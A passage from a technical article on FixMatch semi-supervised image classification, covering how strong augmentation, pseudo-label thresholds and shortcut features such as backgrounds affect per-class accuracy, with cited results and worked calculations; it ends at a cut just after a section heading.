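The hash-pixel experiment comes closest to the first row, but it used contrastive learning and didn't control which features the network had learned. A network may still see overlap if it ignores the unique pattern, so the researchers would have to check its internal descriptions. It could also memorise the pattern and match the pseudo-label without learning the headlight. Failure in the first row would therefore be hard to interpret, but success without any overlap would be strong evidence for feature removal.

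## When does strong augmentation harm the classifier?

Hiding a car's wheel is useful only if the rest of the photograph still identifies the car. The feature-removal theory assumes that every class has two features, each sufficient to identify it, so this condition always holds. Some real classes have only one such feature. If two species of spider differ only in a marking on the back and a CutOut square covers that marking, the strong view could show either species.

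When strong augmentation removes the features that distinguish two species, FixMatch still trains the network to name one of them. If the two species are equally common, the best possible prediction for such a view is 0.5 for each. The loss then stays at 0.69, and the gradient on the pseudo-label's logit keeps a magnitude of 0.5, however long training continues. The gradients from the two species cancel out for features they share, such as legs, but not for the background of an individual photograph. The network can therefore lower the loss further only by memorising photographs or relying on their backgrounds.

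### When a cropped car looks like a wheel

The problem is worse if the strong view looks like an ordinary photograph of another class. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, give the example of a crop that shows only the wheel of a car, in a dataset where "wheel" is also a class. Suppose cars and wheels are equally common, and one car crop in ten shows only a wheel. Then ten of every 11 wheel close-ups are labelled "wheel" and one is labelled "car", so the best prediction is "wheel" with probability 0.91. The class is right, but the probability is below FixMatch's threshold, so unlabelled wheels would drop out of training. If cars are three times as common as wheels and half of their crops show only a wheel, the best prediction becomes "car" with probability 0.6, and the network misclassifies wheels.

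CutOut is probably safer than cropping in this respect, because its blank square shows that something is missing, while a crop leaves no trace.

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) made the first large measurements in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with every label, and varied the minimum crop size from the whole image down to 8% of it, a common setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops became smaller, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they cropped the test images, the trained networks still recognised some classes from 8% of the picture, while accuracy on others began to fall at about 50%. The effects of CutOut and colour changes also varied between classes.

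They also prove a short theorem. Let f* give the true label of any image, f the network's output, and T(x) an altered copy of a training image x with label y. If some alterations change the true label, so that the average of ‖y − f*(T(x))‖² is above zero, and the network still outputs y for every altered copy, then f must differ from f*. This is nearly true by definition, and it concerns only the altered copies. A network that mislabels close-ups of wheels loses test accuracy only if the test images include such close-ups.

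Hidden features can't explain all of the harm either. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cropping failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of classes in a statistical test at 95% confidence. Weight decay, which doesn't alter the images, failed to raise it for 30.3%. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny, cropping failed to raise accuracy for only 0.1% of classes.

### How much of the harm is real?

Kirichenko and colleagues rechecked the ImageNet results with labels that allow several correct answers per image. For the 50 classes that cropping harmed most, the average drop in accuracy shrank from about 5 points to 1. The barn spider turned out to be a poor example of this harm. In their experiments, its accuracy fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but by the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping.

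The remaining harm mostly involved similar classes. About 53% of the confusions on the worst-affected classes were between closely related objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between classes with practically the same meaning. The last 10% were between unrelated classes, such as a bath towel and a pillow. RandAugment also made related classes harder to tell apart, often those that differ in colour or texture.

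Balestriero and colleagues tried not cropping the classes that suffer, but this failed. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that receive more false positives, meaning images of other classes that the network wrongly assigns to them. For example, to protect the wheel class, they would crop images of cars less. For each class that got milder crops, they chose the crop strength that gave the fewest false positives and false negatives in total.

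| Cropping during training | Accuracy, all 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Down to 8% for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Down to 60% for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes with more false positives | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The result in the third row makes sense if the network now sees wheels only in whole photographs, while the remaining close-ups of wheels all come from cars. The change in the last row recovers almost half of the accuracy that milder cropping for every class would restore, and lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points on average.

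This remedy would be hard to use in FixMatch. Counting false positives requires many labelled images, and choosing a crop by class requires knowing the class, but FixMatch has only a pseudo-label for each unlabelled image. CTAugment is the closest equivalent, because it stops using distortions that the network can't handle on labelled images. But it applies the same limits to every class, so it can't use milder distortions for woks than for cars.

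Later papers study class-level harm from other augmentations and ways to reduce it. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies methods that mix images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats training as a two-player game and reports a smaller accuracy gap between classes on five datasets. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports that erasing a tile or applying heavy distortions generally didn't help on images of satellite scenes and skin lesions, because it removed crucial information. In a few cases, strong augmentation helped on the skin images by cutting away the background.

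### Why confident mistakes get through

A wrong pseudo-label can also make the strong view harmful, even when the view still shows plenty of the object. Training then makes the network more confident in its mistake, so the next pseudo-label is more likely to repeat it. *DualFete* (2025) describes this confirmation bias as a cycle in which a network becomes increasingly overconfident and harder to correct.

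A confidence threshold can't reliably stop the cycle, because confidence depends only on the features the network has learned. Suppose a network that has learned only wheels is given an image of a car with unusually large wheels, and it gives "truck" a score of 7, "car" a score of 1 and the other eight classes a score of 0. The probability of "truck" is 0.99. The car's headlight could reveal the mistake, but the network doesn't respond to it yet. If strong augmentation then hides the wheel, training makes the network associate the headlight with "truck", which spreads the error to a second feature.

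In Sohn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FixMatch with a threshold of 0.95 ended training with about 49,100 of the 50,000 images in use, and about 1,700 of those had a wrong pseudo-label. If the network misclassified unlabelled images as often as test images, it made about 2,400 mistakes, so roughly 70% of them passed the threshold. The run with a threshold of 0.99 had about 750 fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but also about 2,200 fewer correct ones. Its test error was slightly higher, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

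Confidence also doesn't measure how the network spreads the remaining probability. The network might assign 0.95 to "car" and the other 0.05 entirely to "truck", or divide that 0.05 among nine classes, and FixMatch treats the two cases alike. *CoVar* (2026) uses this spread as a second measure of reliability. But according to *MTSSL* (2026), a simple threshold is still the main defence against confirmation bias.

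If a network is systematically wrong about a small group of images, more unlabelled data won't help. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) uses labelled images to correct the bias that wrong pseudo-labels cause. *Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) had already tested a debiased version of FixMatch. This kind of correction is harder with only a few labels per class, because the network may have memorised the labelled images, and its mistakes on them would then no longer resemble its mistakes on new ones.

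### Rescuing the images that the threshold discards

Even when the threshold works, it tends to discard the images that would best show where one class ends and another begins. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, 2026) measured this halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100 with 200 labels. Using the network's internal representation of each image, they divided its distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class. A ratio near 1 means the image lies near a boundary. The median was 0.985 for discarded images and 0.425 for those FixMatch used.

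Accepting more images doesn't solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues lowered FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90, accuracy on a fixed set of boundary images rose from 33.28% to 34.15%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. Their method, Boundary Refinement and Correction, which adds a small second network, raised accuracy on the boundary images to 46.08%.

1. The second network proposes a corrected soft label for each low-confidence image, and scores how useful the image would be.
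2. A trial update shows how training on the corrected labels would change the classifier.
3. The loss on labelled and confidently classified images shows whether that change would help.
4. The second network learns from the result, and only the images with the highest scores return to training.

Jiang and colleagues added this to five methods in six settings, using pretrained networks. The error fell in all 30 comparisons, by 1.49 points on average and by 1.34 for FixMatch. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain 30 improvements out of 30. Without the correction, returning the discarded images with their original pseudo-labels gave a higher error than leaving them out. With RegMixMatch, for example, the error rose from 39.55% to 44.51%.

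The method does little about confident mistakes. It leaves them in training and uses them in step 3 to judge whether a correction is good.

### Mixing images lowers confidence

In *RegMixMatch*, Han, Yuan and colleagues (2025) question a standard augmentation, blending two images and their labels. A network trained on a blend of 60% dog and 40% cat learns to predict 0.6 and 0.4. Han and colleagues found that this training also makes the network less confident on ordinary images, so fewer predictions pass the threshold. FixMatch was less accurate when they trained it on blends, although blending usually helps supervised training. This could also explain why Sohn and colleagues got a poor result when they used blends as the strong view. The feature-removal explanation was that blending weakens features without hiding any, and both explanations could be true.

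RegMixMatch keeps the usual strongly augmented views and adds mixed ones, which it makes by shrinking one strongly augmented image and pasting it onto another. It mixes only images whose predictions have a confidence above 0.999, because a lower threshold made confirmation bias worse. On STL-10 with 40 labels, the error was 11.74% with both kinds of view, 15.56% without the mixed views and 15.78% without the unmixed ones.

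It also uses the images with confidence below 0.999. It mixes each one with a confident image of the same predicted class, so that the mixture contains that class even if the low-confidence prediction was wrong. Removing this component raised the error by only 0.56 points, so most of the gain comes from combining clean and mixed views.

With ten CIFAR-10 labels, RegMixMatch reached an error of 4.35%, compared with 8.07% for FreeMatch and 24.79% for FixMatch. Training with all 50,000 labels gave 4.62%. With pretrained networks, however, Jiang and colleagues found that RegMixMatch beat FreeMatch in only three of six settings. These results are evidence against training on mixed images alone, but not against CutOut or RandAugment, which RegMixMatch still uses.

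### Which classes gain?

Average accuracy can rise while some classes fall behind. In *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021), the explanation is that a class the network already recognises well gets accurate pseudo-labels and improves further, while a poorly recognised class gets bad ones. Zhu and colleagues measure the gain for each class with a benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (a_semi − a_base) / (a_ideal − a_base)

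Here a_base is the supervised baseline's accuracy on that class, a_semi is the accuracy after semi-supervised learning, and a_ideal is the accuracy when every image is labelled. If these are 70%, 90% and 95% for cars, the ratio is (90 − 70)/(95 − 70), or 0.8. A negative ratio means the unlabelled images lowered accuracy on that class.

They derive an approximate version of this ratio by comparing upper bounds on the error. With N_L labelled images of a class, N images in all and a baseline error of e, it is roughly

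1 − e / (√(2 ln(4/δ)/N_L) − √(2 ln(4/δ)/N))

when nearly all the images are unlabelled. The bounds hold with probability 1 − δ. With 25 labelled images out of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.55. A class with a baseline error of 20% then has a ratio of about 0.64, and one with an error of 60% has a ratio of −0.09. The break-even point of 55% shouldn't be taken literally, because the derivation compares worst cases. It also assumes a single round of training on fixed pseudo-labels, unlike FixMatch.

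Zhu and colleagues tested MixMatch and UDA on images, but not FixMatch. On CIFAR-10, classes with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, even when every class had the same number of images. Classes lost accuracy more often when labels were few and unevenly distributed. With 20 labels for each of five classes and 10 for each of the other five, two classes lost accuracy under MixMatch and four under UDA. MixMatch only changes images lightly and blends them, so these losses can occur without strong augmentation, and UDA's result suggests that strong augmentation doesn't prevent them.

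Balancing the data helped in a test on detecting toxic language in online comments. Zhu and colleagues divided the comments into eight groups by the race they mentioned and whether they were toxic.

| Training data | Groups with a negative benefit ratio | Standard deviation of the ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | 3 of 8 | 19.28 points |
| 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 2 of 8 | 17.29 points |
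| 400 labels, all data balanced | 1 of 8 | 15.29 points |
| 800 labels, all data balanced | 0 of 8 | 7.64 points |

Doubling the number of labels reduced the spread more than balancing did. Balancing the unlabelled data is also difficult in practice, because it requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

Other remedies act on the predictions. When Sohn and colleagues added ReMixMatch's distribution alignment to FixMatch, the error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels fell from about 49% to 40.14%. FlexMatch and FreeMatch lower the threshold for classes that the network learns more slowly. In Han and colleagues' comparison on the same task, the error was 46.42% for FixMatch, 39.94% for FlexMatch and 37.98% for FreeMatch. These are averages over all classes, so we can't tell from them whether the weakest classes gained most.

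Class-specific thresholds can be too low for rare classes. FlexMatch sets each class's threshold by the number of confident predictions for that class, so it lowers the threshold for a rare class even when the network has learned it well. If a class is a third as common as the largest one and the network has learned both equally well, the rarer class's threshold falls to 0.19, which lets in many wrong pseudo-labels. This may be why FlexMatch does badly on house numbers, where some digits are much more common than others. With 250 labels, its error was 6.59%, compared with 2.02% for FixMatch.

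## Which features does the network come to rely on, and can they be shortcuts?

A network that has learned both the wheel and the headlight may still depend mostly on the wheel. Suppose a truck's wheel adds 15 to the truck score and a car's headlight adds 7 to the car score. The network recognises a car with hidden wheels, but it gives a car fitted with truck wheels a probability above 0.999 of being a truck. Even a network that weighs its features evenly can fail on new photographs if one of those features is a shortcut, such as using grass to recognise cows.

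In Li and colleagues' model, a network that has learned both features of a class can recognize the class from either one alone. The model contains no shortcuts, so its theorems don't cover what happens when one is present, but we can work out some of that from FixMatch's loss.

### If the network learns grass first

Suppose all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand, and the network has learned only the backgrounds. It gives "cow" a probability of 0.99 when the background is grass, and "camel" 0.99 when it is sand. Some of the unlabelled cows stand on sand, so the network labels them "camel". Strong augmentation then hides the background and leaves the animal visible. The network doesn't respond to the cow's shape yet, so it gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on this view.

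The following figures are calculated from the loss, not measured in an experiment. If 90 of 100 unlabelled cows stand on grass, 90 strong views each push the cow score up by 0.5 and the other 10 each push it down by the same amount. The net push is 45 − 5 = +40, so the network starts to learn the cow's shape as a feature of cows. If only 40 stand on grass, the net push is 20 − 30 = −10, and the network starts to learn the cow's shape as a feature of camels.

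More generally, let g be the share of cows on grass, and p the probability of "cow" when the background is hidden. The average push per photograph is

g(1 − p) − (1 − g)p = g − p

so learning stops when p reaches g, unless the network memorises individual photographs. If the contributions of background and shape simply add up, as in the theory's small network, the final predictions are:

| Photograph of a cow | 90% of unlabelled cows on grass | 40% on grass |
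|---|---|---|
| Background hidden | "cow", 0.90 | "camel", 0.60 |
| On grass | "cow", 0.999 | "cow", 0.985 |
| On sand | "camel", 0.92 | "camel", 0.993 |

In the 90% case, the network has learned a genuine feature and linked it to the right class. It still classifies a cow on sand as a camel, because the sand shifts the difference between the two scores by 4.6 toward camel, while the cow's shape shifts it by only 2.2 toward cow.

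The confidence threshold may then correct the mistake. The probability of "camel" for cows on sand has fallen from 0.99 to 0.92, which is below the threshold of 0.95, so FixMatch stops using those images. All the remaining pseudo-labels for cows are correct, so the shape's contribution keeps growing, and once it passes 4.6 the network classifies cows on sand correctly. But if the probability had started at 0.995 instead of 0.99, it would have fallen only to 0.957, and FixMatch would keep using the wrong pseudo-labels. In the 40% case the threshold doesn't correct the mistake, because both groups of cows stay well above it.

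The turning point is 50% with two classes. With more classes it can be lower, because "cow" only has to be the most common pseudo-label among cows. If 40% of cows stand on grass, 30% on sand and 30% on snow, and the network labels the cows on snow "reindeer", it still learns to associate the cow's shape with "cow".

The order of learning matters too. Even if the network already uses a genuine feature, hiding that feature can teach it a shortcut. Suppose instead that the network recognises both animals by their shape, that 90 of 100 cows stand on grass, and that all 100 camels stand on sand. The pseudo-labels are now correct. When strong augmentation hides the animal, 10 views of sand have the label "cow" and 100 have the label "camel", so the network learns that sand means "camel". For a cow on sand, the probability of "cow" drops from 0.99 to 0.91. The prediction is still correct, but its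 confidence is now too low for FixMatch to keep using these photographs, which are the ones that contradict the shortcut.

Which case is more likely depends on how easy the background is to learn. Shen and colleagues sketch an argument, but not a proof, that a network learns a misleading feature at a rate proportional to the difference in how often the feature appears in the two classes. Grass that appears behind most cows and few camels would therefore be learned early. Simplicity bias would also favour a plain green background over the many outlines of a cow.

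### What strong augmentation leaves visible

The calculation assumed that strong augmentation can hide a background, but CutOut is bad at this. If a meadow fills three quarters of the picture, most of it stays visible wherever CutOut's masking square lands, while the square can cover a small cow completely. CutOut will therefore train the network on grass without a cow far more often than on a cow without grass. Colour distortions change the whole picture, so they are more likely to weaken the meadow as a cue.

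Some evidence for this difference comes from research on texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They counted how often a network chose the shape, among the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture, and called this percentage the shape bias. They trained ResNet-50 networks on labelled ImageNet photographs with random crops, and added one alteration at a time to half of the images:

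| Added alteration | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 19.4% | 75.7% |
| CutOut | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 25.2% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Noise | 30.7% | 75.6% |

CutOut hardly changed the preference for texture. This makes sense, since an elephant's skin is still visible around the blank square. Blur and noise, which damage texture across the whole image but leave the outline in place, weakened the preference more.

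Random crops increased the bias toward texture. Replacing them with a fixed centre crop raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 to 28.4%, and it also raised the shape bias of three other architectures. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a random crop cuts through the outline of a large object at a different place each time, which makes shape a less reliable feature than texture. If so, cropping removes a feature and the network learns to rely on what remains, as in Li and colleagues' theory. Here, though, that mechanism strengthens the reliance on texture, which most networks already prefer.

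Texture works well on ordinary photographs but fails on drawings, so whether it is a shortcut depends on the test images. Hermann and colleagues raised the shape bias to 62.2% by combining colour distortion, blur, noise, milder crops and longer training. Accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

All of these networks were trained on true labels, but one comparison suggests that matching two views of an image doesn't by itself change a network's preference between shape and texture. A network trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, had a shape bias of 37.0%, and a supervised network trained with the same augmentations had 40.4%. The augmentations seem to matter more than the source of the training signal.

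Hermann and colleagues also show that a network can contain information it barely uses. They froze networks trained with centre crops and fitted a simple classifier to their activations. The classifier identified the shape in the mixed pictures 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time when it used the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network. Yet AlexNet's own shape bias was only 37.5%. Such a classifier could therefore detect the headlight in a FixMatch network's activations even if the headlight had almost no influence on the network's predictions.

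### Do surviving features crowd out the others?

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, prove a stronger version of this effect for a linear network. In their model, each image has features of its class and an irrelevant feature, such as the background. The alterations slightly disturb the class features but preserve the irrelevant one. There are so many possible backgrounds that nearly every training image has its own. Among networks that minimise the contrastive loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores the class feature completely, however many dimensions its representation has.

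They also consider a representation with too few dimensions to hold every feature. The solution with the smallest weights then keeps the features that vary most between images and drops the rest, which may include the class feature. To test this on real networks, they added a random bit to each CIFAR-100 image as an irrelevant feature. Accuracy on the 100 classes was 11.67% with the narrowest network and 38.51% with one 32 times as wide. Wider networks are generally more accurate anyway, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having room for more features. But in a similar test with digits, adding random bits lowered accuracy, and enlarging the representation raised it.

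This risk is smaller in FixMatch. Contrastive learning trains the network to tell every photograph apart, so a unique background is useful even if it has nothing to do with the class. FixMatch trains the network only to predict a pseudo-label, and a random background doesn't help with that once there are too many photographs to memorise. Labels also help. When Xue and colleagues added a supervised contrastive loss to the unsupervised one, accuracy on the digits with random bits rose from 61.21% to 79.37%. However, neither pseudo-labels nor labels stop the network from relying on grass, because grass does help to predict "cow".

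### Moving a shortcut by two pixels

An alteration can also weaken a shortcut without hiding it. Shen and colleagues took the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10 and added a row of random pixel values to some of the training images. In one version, this was row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs, counting from zero at the top. The test images had no such row, so a network that relied on it would do badly on them.

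In each pass through the data, they moved the row up or down by as much as two pixels and left the rest of the picture alone. The row then lay between positions 7 and 11 for cats and between 20 and 24 for dogs. Its position still revealed the class perfectly, but test accuracy improved. Random cropping, which also moves the animal, could improve it even more. When the original positions were 15 and 16, the shifted positions of the two classes overlapped, and accuracy stayed about the same for almost any share of images with the row.

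This is likely because one frequent feature became five rarer ones, each of which the network learns more slowly. FixMatch should get some of this benefit from the small shifts in its weak augmentation, but the benefit probably doesn't extend to grass. This shortcut depended entirely on its position, whereas a meadow looks the same when moved by two pixels. The networks also had true labels, so the animal itself always indicated the right class. FixMatch would have to take its label from a network that might be relying on the row.

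### Erasing until only the context is left

Masking can also push a network towards the background when it removes too much of the object. *Object Region Mining with Adversarial Erasing*, the early study that outlined dogs by erasing first the head and then the body, reported that the training loss settled at about 0.05 on intact images and at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15 after one, two and three rounds of erasing. The remaining regions were evidently less and less useful for recognising the object.

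The researchers combined the regions found so far and used them to train a second network that outlines objects. They scored its outlines by the overlap with the true object, as a percentage of the area that either one covers:

| Regions combined from | All categories | Car | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 44.9 | 29.2 | 52.0 |
| 2 rounds | 49.5 | 44.2 | 58.9 |
| 3 rounds | 50.9 | 54.5 | 60.5 |
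| 4 rounds | 48.8 | 59.0 | 54.9 |

The average fell in the fourth round because the classifier had started to use the surroundings of some objects. The score for cars was still rising after four rounds, while the score for cows dropped by more than five points. Cars may have more parts that can identify them, or they may just fill more of the frame. Either way, the number of features that masking can expose before it reaches the background varies by class, which matters for the feature-removal theory.

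SA-FixMatch masks only one region per view and doesn't erase it permanently, so it should resemble the early rounds more than the fourth, unless the animal is small enough for one square to cover it.

### Does a new feature replace the old one?

If the network has learned to rely on grass, we would like it to learn the cow and also stop using the grass. Research on contrastive learning shows one case where a network loses its old feature. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) study feature suppression, where a network uses some of the predictive features and ignores the others. They define a feature as suppressed if the distribution of the encoder's representations is the same for every value of that feature.

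"Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?" proves that, under idealised conditions, an encoder can reach the minimum contrastive loss whether it suppresses any given feature or distinguishes all its values. Optimising the loss better therefore can't guarantee that the encoder learns a particular feature. In an experiment with 33 encoders trained on artificial images that vary in colour, shape and texture, encoders with a lower loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse.

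When the task was made harder by concentrating training on telling apart images that already had similar representations, the encoders got better at shape and texture and worse at colour. Robinson and colleagues explain this by showing that if all the images in a comparison have the same colour, colour can't distinguish them, and any encoder that minimises the loss on such comparisons suppresses colour.

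Hiding the grass has a different effect in FixMatch. At least in the theory's small network, the network learns the cow's shape from the strong view without weakening its response to grass, and the many pictures that still show grass keep reinforcing that response. FixMatch should therefore add features more readily than it drops them, which preserves useful features like the wheel but also shortcuts like grass. Deep networks may not follow this pattern, since networks in the MaskTune experiments lost old features after too much training on masked images.

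Robinson and colleagues found a way to keep the old features while adding new ones. Let s⁺ be the similarity between the representations of two copies of one image, and sᵢ the similarity between one of them and a copy of another image i. Their method, implicit feature modification, lowers s⁺ by a small amount ε and raises every sᵢ by ε before computing the loss. This has the same effect as removing some of what currently separates the images from their representations. With s⁺ = 0.9, a single sᵢ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and the usual division by a temperature of 0.2, the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.049, so the pair affects training for longer.

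Training on the average of the modified and ordinary losses improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together. On several standard image sets, the modified loss alone did about as well as the ordinary one (76.0% and 75.9% average accuracy), and the combination beat both. FixMatch's mixture of strongly and weakly augmented images may preserve old features for a similar reason, although it wasn't designed to do so.

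### When pseudo-labels remove a shortcut

To make a network drop grass, training needs photographs in which grass is a poor guide to the class. If the unlabelled set supplies them, pseudo-labels can be enough without any masking, as *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* proves for a linear classifier with two classes. The classifier's score is the sum of a part m that comes from genuine features and a part z that comes from the misleading ones. The sign of the score gives the class, and the loss on an unlabelled example is

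exp(−|m + z|)

which is small when the classifier is confident. In the unlabelled data, z is independent of the class, so it acts as random noise. Suppose z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If m is 3, the average loss is 0.077 with the noise and 0.050 without it, so gradient descent reduces the weight on the misleading feature. If m is 0, the average loss is 0.37 with the noise and 1 without it, so gradient descent increases that weight.

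The outcome depends on which kind of example dominates training, so the theorem assumes well-separated classes and a starting classifier that is fairly accurate and relies only a little on the misleading feature. If even an accurate classifier is so confident on most examples that they produce almost no gradient, a small group with outputs near zero can control training and increase its reliance on that feature. FixMatch's threshold would exclude that group, which may be an advantage here.

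The experiments on neural networks agree with these conditions:

| Misleading feature in the labelled images | Accuracy before pseudo-labels | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour always matches gender (photographs of celebrities) | 81% | 88% |
| Colour matches the digit in 95% of images | 82% | 91% |
| Colour matches the digit in 97% of images | 72% | 67% |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about the cow calculation. A starting accuracy of 72% means that most pseudo-labels were right, which by the g − p rule should be enough to learn a digit's shape correctly, yet accuracy fell. The rule assumes that one view hides the shortcut, but the colour stayed visible throughout these experiments, so the network could keep using it to fit the pseudo-labels. The rule may also be too optimistic. An experiment that hid the colour in one view could distinguish between these explanations.

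### Do more varied photographs help?

The 2020 results led the researchers to recommend large and diverse unlabelled datasets as a way to reduce bias. A more recent study gives a reason for caution. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a student network that learns from the pseudo-labels of a separate, weaker teacher. Their example also involves cows and camels. Let ℓ, u and t be the shares of atypical photographs, such as cows on sand, in the labelled, unlabelled and test data. In the simplest case, with plenty of pseudo-labels and a student that represents backgrounds quite differently from the teacher, the errors are proportional to

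- a + (t − ℓ)²M for the teacher
- 1 + (u − ℓ)²M for the student

where a is at least 2 and depends on how complicated the teacher's description of the background is, and M measures how far atypical photographs differ from typical ones.

With a = 2, M = 10, ℓ = 0.05 and a balanced test set (t = 0.5), the teacher's error is 4.0. The student's error is 1.0 if the unlabelled photographs are as unbalanced as the labelled ones, and 3.0 if they are perfectly balanced. Balance raises the student's error here because the teacher's average prediction is most reliable on the mix of photographs it trained on. More cows on sand mean more photographs with bad labels, as in the 40% case of the cow calculation.

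Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image sets with misleading backgrounds or other attributes, such as land and water birds shown mostly in their usual surroundings. As the unlabelled images became more balanced, the student's lead over a biased teacher shrank, but its lead over a teacher trained on balanced labels grew.

Liu and colleagues used a confidence filter to retrain the student only on the pseudo-labelled images it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less severely than cross-entropy does. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled images were balanced, the filter tended to discard more of the atypical images. Accuracy on the worst-classified group still improved, by 21% in relative terms on the bird photographs when averaged over both kinds of imbalance. Discarding atypical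 images, such as cows on sand, can therefore help a network recognise them if most of the discarded labels were wrong.

The two studies disagree less than their advice suggests, because their training setups differ. In the 2020 study, the network recomputes its pseudo-labels after every training step, so later labels can improve as the network does. Liu and colleagues' teacher never changes, so its mistakes remain in the data. FixMatch also recomputes its labels at every step, so the 2020 study, including its warning about a poor start, is the closer comparison. Liu and colleagues also trained only the student's final layer, so the student could reweight existing features but could not learn new ones. Neither study hides the shortcut in one view while taking the label from the other.

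## Does the explanation hold for pretrained networks, segmentation and text?

The theory starts from a network with random weights, but people who classify photographs now usually start from one pretrained on millions of other images. They then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own labels. Such a network probably responds to both wheels and headlights before it sees its first labelled car. In the theory, Phase I leaves one feature of each class unlearned, and strong augmentation makes the network learn it. A pretrained network may have no such feature left to learn.

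### Features the network has but barely uses

A network can detect a feature without relying on it. Suppose we freeze a pretrained network and train only a new final layer, which computes the car score as

F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the network's responses to the wheel and the headlight. Each labelled car raises the weight wᵢ in proportion to (1 − p)zᵢ, where p is the predicted probability of "car". There is no lottery, because both weights start at zero and nothing mutes the weaker response. If the two responses are equally strong, the weights grow together. With ten classes and the other nine scores at zero, the probability of "car" reaches 0.99 when each feature contributes 3.4. Hiding the wheel then lowers it to 0.77. The push on the car score is 0.23, compared with 0.9 for a network that doesn't respond to headlights at all.

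If the headlight response is half as strong, its weight also grows half as fast, so the headlight contributes a quarter as much as the wheel. Hiding the wheel now lowers the probability to 0.30, and the push is 0.70. Strong augmentation could therefore still help a pretrained network by making it use a feature that it already detects. This is a weaker claim than the theory's, which is that the network learns to detect the feature. The weaker claim fits Allen-Zhu and Li's linearised networks, whose features were also fixed and which performed no worse when ten of them were trained jointly.

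Fine-tuning usually changes more than the final layer. LoRA, a common method, freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a product of rank 4, LoRA trains 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. A change this small can probably redirect existing features more easily than create new ones.

### FixMatch against labels alone

*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unlabelled images still help pretrained networks. It used CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. The six tasks were recognising textures, scenes and satellite images, grading eye disease, counting objects and judging distance. Each task was run with two different numbers of labels, and the table gives the average accuracy over these 12 settings.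 AdaptFormer, like LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the network frozen.

| Network and trained part | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all weights | 47.4% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.5% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| DINOv2, all weights | 43.5% | 38.3% | 37.5% | 40.1% |
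| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 50.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 48.5% |

FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone in every row, and poor tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings without held-out labels, which is realistic but imperfect. But they also report accuracy with the best settings chosen in hindsight, and for CLIP with LoRA it averages 60.1% for labels only and 56.6% for FixMatch.

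The averages don't show how much FixMatch's results varied by task. With the two add-on methods, FixMatch beat training on labels alone in 18 of 48 comparisons. On textures, scenes and satellite images, with the larger number of labels, it won 11 of 12 and tied the other. On eye disease, counting and distance, it won only 4 of 24.

Strong augmentation suits counting poorly, because masking out a square of the image can hide an object and change the correct count. The choice of pseudo-labels evidently mattered a great deal too. In the counting setting with more labels, CLIP with LoRA reached 50.8% from labels alone, 42.6% with FixMatch and 75.4% with FlexMatch, which uses the same kind of weak and strong views as FixMatch.

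### The opposite result on familiar photographs

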